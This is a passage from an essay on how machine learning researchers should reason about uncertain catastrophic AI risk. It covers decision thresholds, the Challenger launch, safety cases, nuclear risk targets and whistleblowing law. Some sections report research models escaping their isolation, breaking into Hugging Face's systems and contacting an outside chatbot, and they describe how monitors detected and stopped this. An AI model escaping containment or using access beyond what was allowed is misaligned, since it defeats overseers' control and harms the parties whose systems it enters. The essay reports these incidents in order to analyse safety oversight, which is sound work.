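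Suppose that 100 out of 2,000 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 30 per cent of the dangerous models and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It will flag 30 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 24 per cent chance of being dangerous, not the 95 per cent that people might infer from the false-alarm rate. It will pass the other 70 dangerous models and 1,805 harmless ones, so a model that passes still has a 3.7 per cent chance of being dangerous.

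If a model passed the test, a scientist could truthfully report that the test found no significant evidence of danger. But if the threshold for postponing is 1 per cent, the engineer should still postpone, because the test was so weak that passing it barely reduced the probability of danger from the original 5 per cent.

The hypothesis a test starts from also matters. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes the usual procedure for comparing a new medical treatment with an existing one. Researchers start from the hypothesis that the two work equally well, and if the trial doesn't reject it, they recommend keeping the old treatment, so uncertainty favours the existing treatment. If a machine learning researcher starts from the hypothesis that her new model is harmless, and carries on unless a test rejects it, uncertainty favours the new model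 instead.

### Guesses, inflated stakes and the cost of delay

Critics of this reasoning can object that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. A civil engineer can use the record of thousands of bridges to estimate the chance that one will fail, but no AI has caused a catastrophe, so a figure such as 5 per cent may reflect little more than how worried the person giving it feels.

The economist Manski criticises the "incredible certitude" of analysts who give exact predictions based on weak assumptions. He would have them report the range that the evidence supports, however wide, and then choose a policy without first settling on one theory. The researcher should heed the warning if the whole range is above the threshold, and can ignore it if the whole range is below.

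If the range straddles the threshold, she needs another rule, such as minimising the largest regret, which economists use. Suppose p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 per cent, with losses of 1 and 99 as before. If p is 5 per cent, ignoring the warning leaves her 4.95 − 0.95 = 4 units worse off than heeding it. If p is 0.1 per cent, heeding it leaves her only 0.9 units worse off than ignoring it, so under this rule she should heed it. With these losses, the rule amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold. Someone can therefore tilt the decision by stretching the top of the range, so she should ask for evidence for both ends.

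A researcher who refuses to estimate p and starts her run anyway is still acting as if p were below the threshold.

A formula that requires less evidence as the possible harm grows can be abused if it puts no upper limit on that harm. Someone could claim that the next training run will destroy a trillion future lives, and the evidence needed to stop it would fall almost to zero. Anyone could then stop any project by claiming a large enough catastrophe.

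One reply is that the same stranger could have claimed that *cancelling* the run would destroy a trillion lives. Without evidence for either story, the researcher has no reason to favour one. She can also estimate p before she considers the stakes, and give the claim no weight unless somebody can describe how the disaster would happen and what evidence would count against it. These precautions don't fully solve the theoretical problem, which philosophers have argued about for years. But the main arguments about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities. If M is only 99 times F, which is far too low a ratio for human extinction, the threshold is 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance is five times that.

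Delay can also cause deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and a researcher may hope that better AI will lead to cures. Suppose a year's delay would postpone medicines that could save a tenth of these people, so that six million more would die. If the delay were certain to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill all eight billion people alive, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.075 per cent. If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, the probability would have to exceed 7.5 per cent.

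These figures are invented and leave out future generations, who would raise the stakes a good deal. Still, the figures suggest that people who disagree about a pause should argue less about how valuable AI will be and more about whether the pause would work. A researcher who wants a pause should be able to explain how she or others would use the extra time.

### The night before the Challenger launch

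The engineers who tried to stop the *Challenger* launch had inconclusive evidence too. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. As Lingenfelter recounts in *Challenger* (2026), that flight had the worst "blow-by", a leak of hot gas past the seals. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the link between cold and leaks was far from clear.

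Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project at Morton Thiokol, told the Presidential Commission investigating the accident that the data was "not totally conclusive" about temperature. But some of it indicated "things going in the wrong direction", and the forecast was far outside the company's experience. NASA found the recommendation unacceptable and asked for more data to show that temperature in itself was a more serious concern than the engineers had said. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and the managers reversed the recommendation. The company later explained that its engineers couldn't prove it was unsafe to fly below 53°F.

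This reversed the usual burden of proof. Before a launch, contractors normally had to satisfy NASA that their hardware was ready. Lund told the commission that this time his team had tried and failed to prove to NASA that the booster would not work.

McDonald refused to sign the launch authorisation, so his boss signed it. McDonald objected that NASA wanted to fly the boosters at temperatures outside the range for which engineers had qualified them. As an engineer, he thought it was enough that nobody had shown the seals would hold, and that he didn't need to show the cold would make one fail.

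Better science would also have helped. NASA and Thiokol had compared the flights on which seals were damaged but paid too little attention to the flights without damage, nearly all of which had launched in warm weather. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) later used records from 23 of the 24 earlier launches (the boosters from the other one had been lost at sea) and estimated that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. Those estimates justified waiting, even without proof that the seals would fail, as long as losing the crew and the shuttle was more than about nine times as bad as a delay, which hardly anyone would deny.

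The Presidential Commission called the launch decision "flawed" because the people who made it didn't know about the 53°F recommendation, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their managers gave in. It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. The demand for proof of danger also contributed to this lack of information, because an objection that fell short of proof was dropped instead of being passed on to them as a serious doubt.

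*Challenger* is an unusually easy case. People remember it because the engineers who warned against the launch were right, and no one keeps a list of the warnings that turned out to be false. NASA could also have waited a few days for warmer weather, whereas a machine learning researcher who postpones a training run may not know what would make it safe to start.

### Why scientists may understate danger

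If scientists speak only when they have established something, the public may hear about a danger too late. James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, made this complaint in *Scientific Reticence and Sea Level Rise* (2007). He thought many of his colleagues privately worried that the ice sheets could break up quickly but were reluctant to say so in public. Scientists fear raising a false alarm more than staying silent while the danger grows, because a false alarm makes them look foolish, while adding too many caveats rarely hurts them. Hansen also believed journals were more willing to accept papers full of caveats.

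In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues examined how earlier forecasts had turned out. They found that climate scientists, including those who wrote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports, had underestimated key changes more often than they had overestimated them, although critics had often accused climate scientists of alarmism. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it came partly from scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who wants to appear dispassionate may come to distrust a conclusion just because it is alarming.

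The Panel's 2007 forecast of sea-level rise, for example, left out future rapid changes in ice flow because scientists did not understand them well enough to model them. The Panel stated the omission clearly, and it was scientifically defensible, but a town planner who used only the range of figures would have planned for a smaller rise than many scientists feared.

Machine learning researchers may not share this bias toward least drama. Manski argues that the scientific community rewards "strong novel findings" and the public rewards simple conclusions, so researchers also have reasons to overstate their results. In 2016, for example, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But researchers as a group have been too cautious about how fast AI would improve. Between large surveys in 2022 and 2023, their combined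 forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

Climate research gives us a reason not to treat scientists' silence about AI catastrophe as reassurance, though it can't tell us how probable such a catastrophe is. Researchers who mention only the dangers they can demonstrate will say little about an unproven one, whether or not it is real. A researcher who privately thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of disaster can remedy this by stating that figure and how little evidence supports it. Exaggerating the risk would break the scientist's own rule of impartiality.

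### What nuclear and aviation regulators tolerate

Regulators of other dangerous technologies have set the acceptable level of risk very low. American aviation rules require any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely to be "extremely improbable", which the regulator interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guideline of one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core. Its 1986 policy proposed one in a million per year for a large release of radioactive material.

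The AI researchers surveyed in 2023, by contrast, gave a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The late 2025 survey of experts is less useful here because its definition of catastrophe included much smaller disasters.

The nuclear guidelines are annual, while the 5 per cent figure for AI is a total. Spread evenly over fifty years, it comes to roughly 0.1 per cent a year. That is about ten times the guideline for damage to a reactor core and a thousand times the one for a large release, and by ordinary standards a technology with these odds would not get a licence. A damaged core may also kill nobody, whereas the AI researchers were estimating the chance of a disaster that would kill or disempower everyone.

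However, nuclear engineers calculate the risk to a core from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and regulators can check their work, whereas the researchers' estimates are opinions, mostly from people with no record of forecasting rare events. The 5 per cent also applies to the whole future of AI, so a single training run carries only part of that risk.

Engineers can also miss their safety targets. At least five commercial reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered core meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the American guideline. If engineers can be wrong by that much about machines they understand, AI researchers could easily be wrong by more, whether they overestimate the risk or underestimate it.

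The comparison shows how far the field is from meeting the standard the public expects elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that AI is thousands of times too dangerous. If an airline objected that a 5 per cent estimate of disaster was subjective, it would have to produce a better estimate before anyone let it fly. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants something similar for new frontier models, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

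### Safety cases

Industries such as nuclear power put the burden of proof on the operator by asking for a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators should have to show that their platforms were safe. Offshore oil companies in Britain have had to write safety cases since the 1990s. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how developers of frontier AI might adopt the method.

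A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The writer divides this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024) did this for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They listed ways a model could help an attacker, chose test tasks to stand in for each, and connected the results to the main claim. If a model fails at tasks easier than a real attack, the developer can argue that it would fail at the attack too. A critic can challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out an attack method missing from the list.

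This template covers only what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument, which works for a model too weak to do the damage. A developer whose model can break into computers must argue instead that it won't, or that other safeguards will stop it, and both are much harder to show.

In July 2026 one of OpenAI's research models escaped the isolation meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later put its largest planned training run on hold. On 28 September the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous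 as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model. OpenAI also concedes that researchers can't yet rely on a model's good intentions alone to prevent harm, so during training it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

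This is close to the engineer's default, and it covers training, which the ACM Code's rule about unpredictable systems does not. Two years earlier, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had also asked developers to explain why their systems were safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. A researcher at a company with such a rule can ask to see the argument that next month's training run is safe, without having to prove that it is dangerous.

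How much this protects the public depends on who judges the argument. According to 日本時事新聞, an internal advisory group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before release. But a company that wants to go ahead still largely decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Becker made the same complaint about the ACM Code's rule on harm.

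The safeguards also have a mixed record. In September a research model found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work went on for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety case written in August could have wrongly claimed that the isolation would hold.

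In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) begins by asking whether people should approach AI safety as engineers or as scientists. Safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system to decide what they are responsible for. They then specify the conditions in which people will use it, identify the harms it could cause under those conditions, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. This work continues from the start of development until the system is retired. Long argues that anyone who tries to do this for a highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific problems.

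The second step would be hard for a general-purpose model. An engineer can design a lift for a certain weight and number of trips, but people use a general-purpose model for almost everything, and a model that can act on its own may end up in conditions nobody specified. An engineer who asks for proof of safety may therefore have to wait for a scientist to work out what that proof would look like.

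Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks safety cases could make things worse. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Companies are also under great pressure to continue, so auditors may approve weak arguments and thereby endorse dangerous work. Westover adds that waiting to decide until a model is ready for deployment is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may not work as well as the driver expects. Thieves could also steal a model or its recipe before any release.

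OpenAI's version partly answers the point about the cliff, since it applies to training too. The danger of false reassurance is more serious. If nobody can write a good safety case, the honest course is to report that, and by the engineer's standard the run should then wait. Westover expects companies to lower the standard until they can meet it. He therefore wants immediate limits on AI research that don't depend on anyone's assessment of a particular model, though he acknowledges that pausing too long could let a hostile rival get ahead.

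### Narayanan and Kapoor on speculative risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose this kind of reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world much as electricity did, gradually and under human control. They consider a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

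They call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero once people learn more. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further observations showed that it would miss. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no amount of study would show that it had been zero all along.

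On this view, people who make speculative claims shouldn't be able to shift the burden of proof onto everyone else just by describing a terrible outcome. Governments should respond with research and measures that help society withstand many kinds of harm, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor are much more critical of restricting who may build powerful AI. Such restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile if those companies failed.

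Their essay from the year before, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, had argued that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor an accepted theory from which to calculate the chance of extinction. It also argued that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Their argument is strong when a government wants to stop other people from doing something, but weaker when a researcher is deciding what to do herself, because postponing her own training run doesn't restrict anyone else's freedom. The principle about controversial beliefs also applies to the belief that a much more capable model will be safe, which is controversial too. A company that acts on that belief exposes everyone to the consequences if the belief is wrong.

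Some loss of control has become less speculative since the essay, because OpenAI's model escaped its isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a break-in at one company is far from a catastrophe, and that ordinary security work can fix the faults that allowed it.

When astronomers learned that the asteroid might hit Earth, they kept watching it, which was inexpensive and had no effect on its path. But a researcher may have to build a more powerful model to find out whether it is dangerous, and building it creates the risk. She can reduce that risk by first learning as much as possible from weaker models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI's explanation in August that it was doing smaller training runs and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with the largest one.

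## When to report, warn or refuse

Besides running smaller tests, a researcher who thinks a catastrophic-risk claim may be right can report the danger inside her organisation, warn the public, refuse the work or leave, and decide which of her results to publish. A colleague who thinks the claim is wrong also has to decide how to respond if someone brings her such a report or she hears a public warning she believes is false.

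### Reporting inside the organisation

Scientists and engineers both have good reasons to report a danger internally. A scientist wants to show her evidence to people who might find a mistake in it, and an engineer wants to tell whoever can stop the work.

The ACM Code requires computing professionals to report signs of risk, but it also warns that "capricious or misguided" reports can do harm. A report is capricious if the researcher hasn't looked into the matter. "Misguided" is harder to interpret, but it makes more sense to judge a report by how carefully she assessed the evidence beforehand than by whether it turned out to be right. If every mistaken report counted as misguided, nobody could safely report a danger she considered 5 per cent likely, because 95 out of 100 such reports would be false alarms. ACM also tells professionals to seek review from their peers, so she could ask a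 colleague to look for an innocent explanation.

A false alarm inside a company usually takes up a few days of a few people's time, while a false public warning can frighten people, damage a business and make the next warning harder to believe. So evidence too weak to take to a newspaper may be strong enough to email to the head of safety. The email should describe what the researcher saw, how it could lead to disaster, how likely she thinks that is, and what test would change her mind.

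Suppose the email reaches a manager who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction. As a scientist, he should explain why he disagrees, but as an engineer he should still pass the email on, with his disagreement attached, to whoever decides about the training run. Before the *Challenger* launch, nobody passed the Thiokol engineers' objections on to the officials who made the final decision.

He also shouldn't insist that somebody must have broken a rule. The Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing for engineers and technicians* (2025), written for British engineers, covers concerns about "wrongdoing, risk or malpractice affecting others", and a risk can be serious even when everyone has followed the rules.

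### De George's conditions for going public

If the managers do nothing, the researcher may consider telling the public. The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for this while discussing the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the five conditions, which amount to these:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
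2. The engineer has told her superiors about her concerns.
3. If they did not satisfy her, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.
4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. She has strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

An engineer may go public if she meets the first three conditions, but she has a moral obligation to do so only if she meets all five.

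De George had an ordinary product in mind, and his conditions are hard to apply to an AI catastrophe. Nobody can show that a model *will* kill millions of people, so if the first condition required that, a researcher could never warn anyone in advance. Counting a serious risk as a harm is more reasonable, and people do this when they complain about a factory that stores explosives next to a school.

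Meeting the third condition takes time. If the training run starts next month and the board meets in three months, a researcher who exhausts every internal channel will be too late. A later version, published by TU Delft, clearly improves on this by letting her skip internal steps if taking them would be unreasonable given the danger to other people or to herself.

Her evidence is unlikely to meet the fourth condition if she claims that the next model will cause a catastrophe, because impartial experts disagree about that. She has a better chance with a narrower claim. For example, she might have records showing that the model escaped its isolation in a test and that the company plans to use the same isolation for a much more capable one. An impartial observer could conclude from those records that the plan is reckless without believing that disaster is likely.

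The fifth condition is the hardest to meet, because a warning might persuade one company to stop while its competitors carry on, and the researcher can't know beforehand whether governments will respond. De George's standard therefore often permits her to warn the public about AI but hardly ever requires her to.

Requiring researchers to warn only when they have strong evidence that a warning will work seems too lenient when the possible harm is so large. A 10 per cent chance of preventing a disaster would not meet that standard, yet few people would excuse someone who kept quiet about a bomb because the police would probably arrive too late. Still, De George was right to make people ask what a warning will achieve. A researcher who can't identify anyone who could act on her warning should think again about whom to tell.

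### Davis's account of complicity

Michael Davis, who wrote with Luegenbiehl about Lund, rejected De George's approach in the 1990s. He pointed out that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they reveal, sometimes because it has already happened, and that they often suffer badly for trying. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch, testified to the Presidential Commission after the astronauts had died, so he could not have been trying to save them. Yet most people regard his testimony as a classic case of whistleblowing.

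For Davis, the main reason to blow the whistle is to avoid taking part in a wrong. In his view, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through work she does voluntarily, and if she correctly and justifiably believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. She doesn't have to show that speaking out will succeed. Defenders of De George have replied that Davis misread De George's conditions and the famous cases, including *Challenger*.

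Davis's account is easier to apply to an uncertain catastrophe, because a company can do wrong by taking a risk even if nothing bad happens, just as a drunk driver does wrong even if he gets home without hitting anyone. If a company exposes everyone to an unreasonable danger by training a model, the researchers who help contribute to that wrong as soon as training starts.

But they must first decide whether the danger is unreasonable, and two people who both give catastrophe a 5 per cent chance may disagree about that. One may think no company has the right to take such a risk, while the other may think a more reckless company will build the model anyway, so her own employer is making everyone slightly safer. Davis's account does not settle this disagreement.

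His account also makes duty depend on a person's contribution. The researcher who designed the training run must speak up sooner than a colleague who works on payroll software, even if both know the same facts. This seems right, but it doesn't mean the colleague owes nothing. A passer-by who sees smoke coming from a house should call the fire brigade even if he had no part in starting the fire.

Someone who follows Davis may also care more about her own innocence than about the people in danger. She could post a warning too vague to use and feel she had done her duty. A sensible approach would use Davis's account to decide who has to speak, and De George's fifth condition, which concerns results, to help decide how.

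### Confidential evidence and the "Right to Warn"

Researchers have often promised not to reveal the documents that might convince an impartial observer. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

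One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI that year. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its agreements.

The signatories asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, not for freedom to publish everything. They accepted that employees should use this channel first once it existed, but wanted to be able to go to the public until then. De George also put company channels before public disclosure, although he assumed that companies had channels worth using.

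The ACM Code allows a professional to disclose confidential information if it is evidence that somebody has violated the law, the organisation's rules or the Code itself. Because the Code requires "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems, records showing that a team had ignored those risks would be evidence of a violation of the Code even if the team had done nothing illegal. But the professional may disclose such records only to "appropriate authorities", which probably don't include newspapers.

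The ACM Code allows members to break a rule when they have a compelling ethical justification. They should consider challenging the rule through existing channels first, and they must accept responsibility for breaking it. A researcher who publishes a confidential report because she believes many lives depend on it could defend herself under the Code, but she could not expect it to protect her job.

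She also has her own reasons to be careful with secrets. A document describing how a model helped someone design a pathogen would be useful to terrorists, and a description of a security flaw would be useful to thieves. She can often avoid both problems by telling the public that a danger exists and giving the details to someone with the power to inspect the company. The public then has to take her word for it until the inspector reports, which is a smaller problem.

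### What the law protects

The main American law written for this situation is California's SB 53, passed in 2025. It forbids frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models, from punishing or contractually silencing certain employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If the company dismisses her for reporting it, she can sue. Once she shows her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

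That reversal matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the misconduct it alleged, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than is usual for this subject. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The definition covers developing a model as well as deploying it, so the law could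 apply to a training run.

Human extinction would meet the threshold of more than 50 deaths, but the danger must also be specific. An employee who told the attorney general that superintelligence might one day kill everyone would probably have a weak claim to protection. She would have a stronger claim if she reported that a particular model had repeatedly defeated the safeguards her company planned to rely on.

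LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several other limits:

- Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have protection when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Courts may have to decide whether that includes the people who train models.
- Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
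- The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even when the danger is imminent.
- The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages.

Legislators had considered protecting contractors but removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

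A researcher who isn't sure whether the law covers her may do better to report that her company broke a promise. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they must not make materially misleading statements about those risks. The law protects any employee who reports a violation of these rules to the government. So she might be protected if she reported that the company had skipped a test it had promised to run, even if she wouldn't be for reporting that a model was dangerous.

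Large developers must also give their safety staff an anonymous internal channel, send each person who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If someone reports a concern about a training run that starts in a month, the quarterly report could reach the directors two months after the run begins.

No federal law provides the same protection. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that the rules for private companies mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed either by late August.

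Grassley's bill would protect anyone who reasonably believes she is reporting a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of deaths. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, writes that it would cover contractors and former employees, and that companies could not make people sign away these rights. The bill would protect reports to superiors, regulators, law enforcement or members of Congress, but not to journalists, so someone who warned the whole public would still be at some risk.

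### Whether machine learning expertise is enough

A researcher who warns the public, or tells it not to worry, usually relies on her authority as an expert. But expertise in machine learning covers only part of a catastrophic-risk claim. Suppose the claim is that a future model will be able to break into most computer systems, will try to, will get past its makers' safeguards, and will then do damage humanity can't recover from. She knows a good deal about whether models are acquiring that ability, and something about how they come to pursue goals nobody intended. She may need a security specialist to judge the safeguards. Whether humanity could recover depends on power grids, armies, food supplies and governments, and she may know no more about those than any other member of the public.

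People who dismiss the claim have an advantage because they need to refute only one step. A researcher who shows that a certain kind of model will never acquire the ability has refuted the whole scenario, even if she knows nothing about power grids. But to say that AI poses no risk of catastrophe, she would also have to rule out every other route, which takes at least as much knowledge as affirming one of them.

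David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering, showed how to warn people without claiming more than one knows. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the US government on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day, but Parnas resigned within weeks and explained why in a series of short papers. He argued that nobody could ever trust this software, because programmers would have to write it for conditions they couldn't predict, and its first realistic test would be a nuclear war. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to defence research.

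Parnas could reach this conclusion without expertise in missiles or Soviet strategy because it depended on how people find mistakes in large programs, a subject he knew very well. Other members of the panel, who were also competent, stayed and later reported that the software was feasible if the designers chose a simpler, less centralised system. A professional's judgement can therefore be well founded and still be disputed by her peers.

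The nearest equivalent for a machine learning researcher would be to say that nobody has a test that could show the next model to be safe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said something close to this in September. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for ensuring that a system far more capable than people does what they intend. He also wrote that he personally puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

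Hubinger is one of the best-placed people in the world to make the statement about the plan. His estimate of the chance of extinction deserves less weight because it depends partly on matters outside his field, though he rightly labelled it as personal. Under the Code, professionals should be honest about the limits of their competence, but they don't have to keep quiet. If only people who understood every step could speak, nobody could warn or reassure the public.

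### Informing the public without losing its trust

Scientists in particular worry that speaking out will cost them their reputation for impartiality. People listen to them because they seem to have no stake in the answer, and a scientist who campaigns for a pause may come to look like a lobbyist. If she later publishes evidence that models are dangerous, readers may suspect that her views biased the results. The public may also trust her colleagues less, even though they never campaigned.

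The worry that advocacy damages a scientist's credibility is reasonable but probably exaggerated. John Kotcher and colleagues tested it in 2017 by showing 1,235 Americans statements from an invented climate scientist. In some versions he reported a finding or described a danger, and in others he called for a particular policy. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations, not when he called for limits on emissions from coal plants. So the audience may object to the policy rather than to advocacy itself. But the experiment tested a single statement about climate change, and someone who campaigned for years about AI might lose more credibility.

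Even Weber would have let a scientist tell the public what she knows, and keeping quiet about a danger to seem impartial is hardly impartial. She can protect her credibility by separating her findings from her politics. For example, she can report the finding that her monitors missed a third of the forbidden actions, and separately recommend, as a citizen, that governments stop the next training run. A researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated should do the same, because "we should build faster" is also a recommendation.

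Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, after about ten years there, to remove a conflict of interest. He couldn't be a disinterested adviser to the public while he worked for a company that sold AI. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it would affect Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly. Because he wasn't exposing any wrongdoing, neither De George's conditions nor Davis's apply very well to him.

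Not everyone can leave as Hinton did. He was 75, famous and able to retire, whereas a 28-year-old researcher may depend on her employer for her salary and sometimes her visa. If she stays, she should at least disclose who pays her, as the Code's rule on conflicts of interest requires. So should anyone whose employer raises money by warning about AI.

### Refusing or leaving

A researcher can refuse one piece of work without leaving her job. McDonald did this when he refused to sign off on the *Challenger* launch. A machine learning researcher could decline to start a training run until she had seen the argument that it was safe. Refusing is often better than resigning, because she keeps her access to the evidence and can come back to the work if somebody answers her objection.

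A researcher who sees herself as an engineer has a clear ground for refusing, since she may not put her employer's schedule ahead of public safety. If she sees herself as a scientist, she mainly has the freedom to choose what to study. She needs no justification for moving to another project, but nothing in the value-free ideal requires her to move. Any such obligation has to come from the ordinary duty not to be reckless, which Douglas thought scientists share with everyone else.

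A researcher who thinks the catastrophic-risk claim is wrong has no reason to refuse the work. But she should not treat a colleague's refusal as disloyalty, or quietly take over the work without asking why the colleague objected. When Allan McDonald refused to sign Thiokol's recommendation to launch Challenger, the company easily found someone else to sign it.

Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. The excuse is sometimes true, and then resigning may change only who does the work. If the careful researchers leave a company, careless ones will train its models. But this reasoning could keep a careful researcher from ever resigning, since there will always be somebody less careful. She can guard against that by writing down in advance what would make her leave, and showing it to a friend who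 doesn't work there.

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who quit in September, rejected an argument of this kind. He had spent three years studying how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would be as responsible. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development.

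Coxon's complaint resembles an engineer's, because he accused the companies of putting competition before public safety. But he doesn't appeal to a code of ethics or professional duty in the posts that Nolan and Huamani quote, and neither of them reports anyone else who did so when resigning in 2026. Parnas is the clearer example of someone who left because of what his profession required.

Two of Coxon's colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, spoke up without leaving. Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Their example shows that researchers at some companies can now warn the public and keep their jobs, at least for a while.

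By Davis's reasoning, though, a public warning may not be enough. If the company is doing wrong, a researcher who describes the wrong accurately but keeps helping with it is still contributing to it. Hubinger and Marks could answer that they work on making models safer. That is a good answer if their work reduces the danger, but not if it mainly makes a dangerous run look acceptable. A researcher whose job is to make models more capable would find it harder to give that answer.

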